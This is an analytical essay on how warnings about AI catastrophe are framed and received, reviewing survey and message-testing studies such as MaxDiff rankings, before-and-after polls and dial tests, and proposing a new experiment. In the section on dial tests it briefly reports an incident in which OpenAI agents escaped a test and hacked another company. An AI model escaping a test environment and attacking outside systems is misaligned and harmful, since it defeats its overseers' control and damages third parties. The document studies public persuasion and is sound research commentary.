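Amodei's wording shows how a warning about AI can excuse the companies building it. He writes that "Humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power" without saying that companies including his own, Anthropic, are handing it over. Foust and Murphy criticized climate reports for the same kind of omission. Elsewhere in the essay, though, Amodei argues for government rules that would bind Anthropic as well as its rivals.

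Who uses the comic frame matters a great deal. Critics who tell a company that it is making a mistake are asking it to change, while the company's head, when he says that humanity is immature, is asking everyone else for patience. An audience can distinguish the two by whether the speaker names a particular error of his own and says what he will do differently, as Kapoor and Narayanan did.

The comic frame still allows people to hold AI's builders responsible. A court can order a careless company to pay for the damage it causes without finding that its managers are wicked, and the kind of liability Kapoor and Narayanan propose would work this way.

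## Message tests with conservative, liberal and general audiences

Dario Amodei believes that talk of inevitable doom caused a backlash, and Eliezer Yudkowsky believes that people need to hear the danger stated plainly. Both are guessing about how audiences respond, which some campaigners and researchers have tried to test by showing ordinary people warnings about AI. Their results seem to conflict. Extinction ranked last when Americans compared six kinds of message about AI, but an audience at Harvard was more worried after spending an hour on extinction.

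### Extinction compared with jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, looked for messages that would make people act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three each on children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. In October 2025, each of 1,063 Americans saw 15 random sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Each message appeared about 3,500 times in total.

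Pollsters call this method maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. It stops people from rating everything as important, which they often do when they judge messages one at a time. Messages about jobs scored highest. Messages about children also scored very well, and varied least from one wording to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, and those about existential risk had the lowest average score. Existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds put it fourth out of six. Trippenbach and colleagues slightly overstate this result in their abstract, where they call existential risk the weakest theme "across all demographics".

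MaxDiff scores rank messages against each other, so a low score doesn't mean that a message has no effect or drives people away. Someone who would sign a petition after reading any of the four messages still has to call one of them the least compelling. The study also had no control group that read no message, and nobody had a real petition to sign. The results can help a campaigner with money for one advertisement choose a subject, but they can't show whether talking about extinction causes backlash.

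Three messages are also a small sample of what someone could say about a subject. One message about an AI therapist did so badly that it pulled down the average for the mental health theme. Without it, the average was zero, because people picked the other two messages as best about as often as worst. Three different messages about extinction might have scored better too.

Job loss was the winning subject, but people in focus groups rarely connected it with politics. They cared a great deal about losing their jobs and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone who thinks this way could find a message about jobs very compelling and respond by signing up for a course rather than taking political action.

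Trippenbach and Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for groups that might pressure governments over AI. Their co-authors work for Blue State, an agency, and the Centre for Future Generations. All four want regulation that would reduce the risk of catastrophe as well as everyday harms, and they tell readers in the AI safety community that "we were all moved to action" by early warnings of mortal danger. So they had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last. But they also wrote the messages, and the result supports their strategy of starting with everyday harms and then pressing for laws broad enough to cover catastrophic ones.

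### Whether people avoid thinking about death

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations for the result. The first comes from terror management theory, which holds that people who are reminded that they will die defend themselves by clinging more tightly to what they already believe. A title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would then catch people's attention but immediately give them a motive to dismiss it. Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest that people underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, so a scenario like *AI 2027* feels unrealistic to them, and that people engage more readily with dangers they can connect to their own lives.

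They admit that they have no direct experimental evidence that this happens with warnings about AI, and their own results fit the idea badly. The messages about children did well, although people in the focus groups kept bringing up two teenagers who had died by suicide after conversations with chatbots. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored better than those about inequality, which threatens hardly anyone's life, and appealed most to the oldest respondents and to Trump voters. These results would still fit badly if people avoided only the thought of their own death, because a nuclear or biological weapon could kill them as surely as a superintelligence could.

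Trippenbach and colleagues discuss a similar exception, the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which changed opinions about nuclear war by depicting a nuclear war. They explain this by noting that millions of viewers still remembered the Second World War. That is reasonable, but it relies on what viewers had experienced rather than on whether the film reminded them of death, so it supports the explanation about personal connection instead.

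Some people may also not believe the message. In a Rethink Priorities survey, nearly a quarter of the Americans who disagreed with the 2023 extinction statement said that AI would not cause extinction. They would have little reason to choose a message about extinction, even if thinking about death didn't frighten them. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking people whether they believe AI could cause extinction before showing them the messages. If believers also avoided the extinction messages, fear of death would become a more plausible explanation.

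### What arguments do to people's estimates

Another way to test a message is to ask people how likely a catastrophe is, show them an argument, and ask again. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four such polls of about 570 Americans in total. Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran the polls in 2024, using ten arguments they had written up that AI could threaten humanity. Each participant read one of these, or a control argument, and rated how compelling it was.

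At first the arguments seemed to backfire, as 21 people lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. Grace and Young eventually suspected that the counterarguments they had listed under each argument were the cause. When they removed these, estimates rose slightly overall. In the main poll of 500 people, 20 percent raised their estimate, 15 percent lowered it, and the average rose by about 1.3 points. Even that rise is uncertain, because a gap of about 100 against 75 would occur roughly one time in 15 if people who changed their answer were equally likely to go up or down.

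As a control, Grace and Young included the argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production, and presented it as a threat to humanity like the others. It was among the worst at raising participants' risk estimates, but they ranked it third most compelling. One participant rated a different argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their risk estimate from 26 percent to zero. Whether people call an argument compelling evidently has little to do with whether it changes their minds. Grace and Young call their polls "small and scrappy", and the exact ranking of the arguments means little because the main poll had only about 45 people per argument.

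The rise at Harvard was larger. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk on March 11, 2026, about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, questioned him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. Before and after the event, people chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power.

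Of roughly 180 people who attended, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate rose from about 51 to 57 percent. The median rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this makes the change look bigger than it was, because each answer covered a wide range and a few people changing their answers could move the median into the next range. Most people (61 percent) gave the same answer both times.

| How much people said they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
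|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(One other person had heard nothing about the subject before.)

The change was largest among newcomers, who had the most to learn. However, Kestin and Soares waited until after the talk to ask people how much they had known beforehand. People who had just discovered how much there was to know might have given lower answers than they would have before the talk. The decline among experts is based on only two people.

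The audience was also unusual. They had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with "everyone dies" in its title, and 93 percent already agreed with the 2023 extinction statement before Soares spoke, compared with 70 percent in a national poll and about 40 percent in a survey of Harvard undergraduates. The comparison also leaves out half of the audience. If those people did not change their minds, the average rise among everyone present was about 3 points. Nobody surveyed a similar group that hadn't heard the talk, and some people may have given the answer they thought the speaker wanted, though the survey was anonymous.

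Soares gave the talk and co-wrote both the book and the study, so he had an obvious interest in showing that the event worked. He and Kestin did publish the experts' decline and the limits of the sample along with the favorable results. An independent researcher could repeat the survey at other events and have half of the audience answer the second set of questions before the talk instead of after it.

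Counterarguments reversed the effect in Grace and Young's polls but not at Harvard, where Kestin raised several. This may be because Soares could answer them. Kestin asked, for example, whether AI models trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI would have. A reader of the AI Impacts post had similarly suggested putting a reply under each counterargument. In public debate, an audience may not hear both the objection and the reply.

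People who already know the field seem harder to persuade. In a survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), participants read material on AI safety and became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to rule out chance. This fits the Harvard results, though neither study had enough experts to be conclusive.

### Executives' warnings and a real incident

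The 2023 extinction statement relied on the authority of its signatories. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives some evidence about who accepts that kind of authority. In a dial test, listeners turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious ran these tests in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women in late July and mid-August 2026.

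In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. By August, the full story had come out about OpenAI agents that escaped a test and hacked another company, so Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of the incident. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" and says the risks no longer seemed like implausible fearmongering.

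This is limited evidence of the incident's effect. Engagious doesn't say how many people took part, what scores they gave or who paid for the research. In the August script, Engagious also replaced a weak claim that AI makes people dumber with a more successful one that AI is dehumanizing, and acknowledged that the danger sounds like science fiction. Any of these changes could have made people more receptive. To isolate the incident's effect, a researcher would have to assign people at random to scripts that differed only in that part.

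The tests were also practice for a campaign. Engagious was looking for a persuasive case for AI safety rules, and the only opposing script made large promises about health, food and the economy that participants mostly didn't believe. A real opponent might instead attack the people giving the warning, as critics did with Jacob Coxon, or ask why anyone should trust the government to regulate AI. One liberal woman in the tests asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

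Still, the result is plausible. Conservatives who distrust technology executives have no reason to accept their word about the future, but they can judge a hack that has already happened. *Persuasion in the Era of Distrust* (Kim, 2025) tested a similar contrast with 1,435 people who read about climate change in Miami. Readers accepted an article more readily when it explained how scientists had reached their findings than when it relied on the scientists' authority, but their support for climate policies did not increase in the same way.

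Grace and Young also found that expert opinion was the least effective of their arguments. This could be more evidence against relying on authority, or the probability they quoted might explain it. In their argument, experts put the chance of extinction at a figure such as 5 percent, while participants started with an average estimate of 24 percent. As a commenter on the post pointed out, participants who trusted the experts might have lowered their estimates to match. Quoting a small probability to alarm people may therefore reassure those who had feared worse.

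### Concern, priority, policy support and action

The studies seem to contradict one another partly because they measure different things. A nurse might think there is a one-in-five chance that AI will cause a catastrophe and gladly vote for a law requiring an off switch, but worry more about her rent and never have written to a politician. The warnings would appear to have worked on her if a study measured concern or policy support, but not if it measured priorities or letters to Congress.

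Trippenbach and colleagues illustrate the first difference. They cite several polls in which about 60 percent of people were concerned about losing control of AI. In their own organization's survey of five countries, 57 percent were concerned about AI's effect on jobs. The questions differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that people worry about both. Yet messages about jobs did far better when people had to choose which message would make them act. The same survey found that people ranked AI as a whole below war, climate change and unemployment.

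In the July dial tests, participants backed six measures, including government testing of AI systems and a required "kill switch", whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general. Some conservative men worried that rules would bind the United States but not China, and most of them wanted a binding international agreement, the kind of arrangement Peter Thiel fears.

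A message has little room to raise support that is already high. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that 86 percent of likely voters in June 2026 wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful AI systems. Even a message that convinced half of the remaining voters would add only 7 points. In the same poll, support for oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on how the question framed it, so a question's framing can change measured support more than many messages do.

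Conversely, concern can rise while views about policy stay the same. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarizes an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang with 2,440 American adults. One group read that AI would cause widespread job losses by 2026, another by 2030 and a third by 2060, while a control group read no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts increased concern about unemployment. They did not change support for limiting automation, paying for retraining or giving everyone a basic income.

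In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show that the link between concern and support for policies can depend heavily on the subject. Their participants wrote stories with an AI about a distant problem disrupting their own lives. The problem was cuts to science funding in one experiment and a cyberattack on satellites in the other. Compared with reading an expert's story, writing one with an AI made both problems feel closer by almost the same amount (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). But support for policies rose by 0.16 standard deviations for science funding and 0.54 for satellites. Personal stories might therefore make an AI catastrophe feel closer, as Trippenbach and colleagues would hope, and still have an unpredictable effect on what people want governments to do.

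None of the tests of catastrophe messages recorded whether people later acted, so campaigners against AI catastrophe still have to guess which message would bring people to a march. Trippenbach and colleagues came closest by asking which message would make people act, but people often misjudge what they will do. In the climate experiments, messages that changed opinions often failed to increase donations.

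### Changing the subject and changing the frame

Comparing a message about jobs with one about extinction can measure which subject appeals to people, but not how to tell the story of either one. A message about jobs can be tragic in Burke's sense, with greedy executives and layoffs that nobody can prevent, and a message about extinction can be comic if it describes a mistake that governments and companies can still correct. To compare the tragic and comic frames, a researcher has to keep the danger the same and change who is to blame, how fixed the ending is or what the audience can do.

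Nobody appears to have published an experiment that does this for AI catastrophe. Several come close in one respect.

Menon and Zhang varied how soon AI was forecast to automate jobs, which is part of O'Leary's topic of time. Shorter forecasts generally did not make people more concerned than longer ones, even though the dates were 34 years apart. People did predict that automation would come somewhat sooner, according to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, but Menon and Zhang concluded that beliefs about it are "stubborn". If the same holds for extinction, a speaker who names an early year risks being wrong in public without making the audience much more concerned. But losing a job is very different from dying, and ScienceBlog reports that Menon and Zhang ran the survey in March 2024, when AI could do much less.

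In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) varied who seemed to be acting in their texts. One version described recommendation systems as "smart engines" that influence what people buy. In the other, companies used the systems to influence people. This is very close to the change Foust and Murphy wanted in climate reporting.

Among 718 people who read about recommendation systems or language models, the change in wording had no clear effect on how much responsibility they gave to users, developers or the AI itself when something went wrong, or on their fear of losing control. The result counts against the idea that naming the people behind a technology is enough to make readers hold them responsible, at least after one reading. It is weaker evidence about scapegoats, because the texts were neutral explanations that accused nobody of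 doing wrong. The researchers also didn't vary agency in the sense of the audience's power to change the ending.

Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Afterward they thought AI was worse for society and had less confidence that testing could make it safe. The second change matters because people who doubt the remedy may feel powerless. But Hou and colleagues asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, and the later ones may have drawn more pessimistic answers. They also had no comparison group for these articles. The result about society is more reliable because they asked the same question both times.

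In Grace and Young's tests, the arguments that raised estimates most were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, rather than AI systems as dangerous new agents. One of the successful arguments, as worded in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, is that people who broadly agree today might, with much more power, choose outcomes that others would find catastrophic. That argument has no villain, so its success suggests that people can take a danger seriously without one. The evidence is weak, though, because the arguments differed in many other ways and few people read each of them.

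The FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, has run much larger experiments on how to talk about AI. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises people to move away from stories about "inevitable harms", which is similar to the advice of O'Leary and of Foust and Murphy. However, its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) explains that the messages tested on 7,867 adults were about what AI is and the bias in it. The advice may not apply to messages about extinction, because people can correct a biased system afterward but can't undo extinction.

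| Study | What differed between the messages | What it can say about tragic and comic framing |
|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | The subject, such as jobs or extinction | Nothing directly |
| Kestin and Soares | Nothing, since everyone heard the same talk | Nothing directly |
| Engagious | Executives' warnings or a real incident, along with other changes | Something about authority, but not about blame or agency |
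| AI Impacts | The argument, and whether counterarguments followed | A hint about blame |
| Menon and Zhang | The date of job losses | Something about time, but not for extinction |
| Hou and colleagues | Whether AI or people seemed to be acting | Something about responsibility, but not about villains |
| FrameWorks Institute | Definitions, metaphors and values in messages about bias | Possible lessons about framing, but not for extinction |

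Another limit of the Harvard survey is that Kestin and Soares asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". This matches the "if" in the book's title, so someone could answer 95 percent and still expect a treaty to prevent the catastrophe. The survey had no question that would show whether respondents expected this.

The missing experiment would not be hard to run. The two invented warnings about the company Meridian differ in blame, ending and agency, so comparing them would not show which difference mattered. Researchers could write four versions, two that portray the managers as wicked and two that portray them as mistaken. In each pair, only one version would give readers a believable way to help stop the next machine. All four would report the same test result, predict the same deaths and ask for the same halt.

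The experiment would need to measure a real action, such as writing to a representative. Suppose 20 percent of people write after reading that the managers are wicked, and 25 percent after reading that they are mistaken. Researchers would need about 2,200 people, divided among the four versions, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. They would need about four times as many to detect a five-point difference in the effect of blame between readers who are given something to do and readers who are not. Both sample sizes are feasible, since the largest climate experiments had more participants.

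Some participants should also read a reply from Meridian's defenders, because Grace and Young's polls suggest that a counterargument can cancel or reverse a small effect. Researchers would have to recruit some people who work at AI companies. Burke's theory predicts that calling developers wicked will make them fight back, and a sample of the general public would include too few developers to test this.
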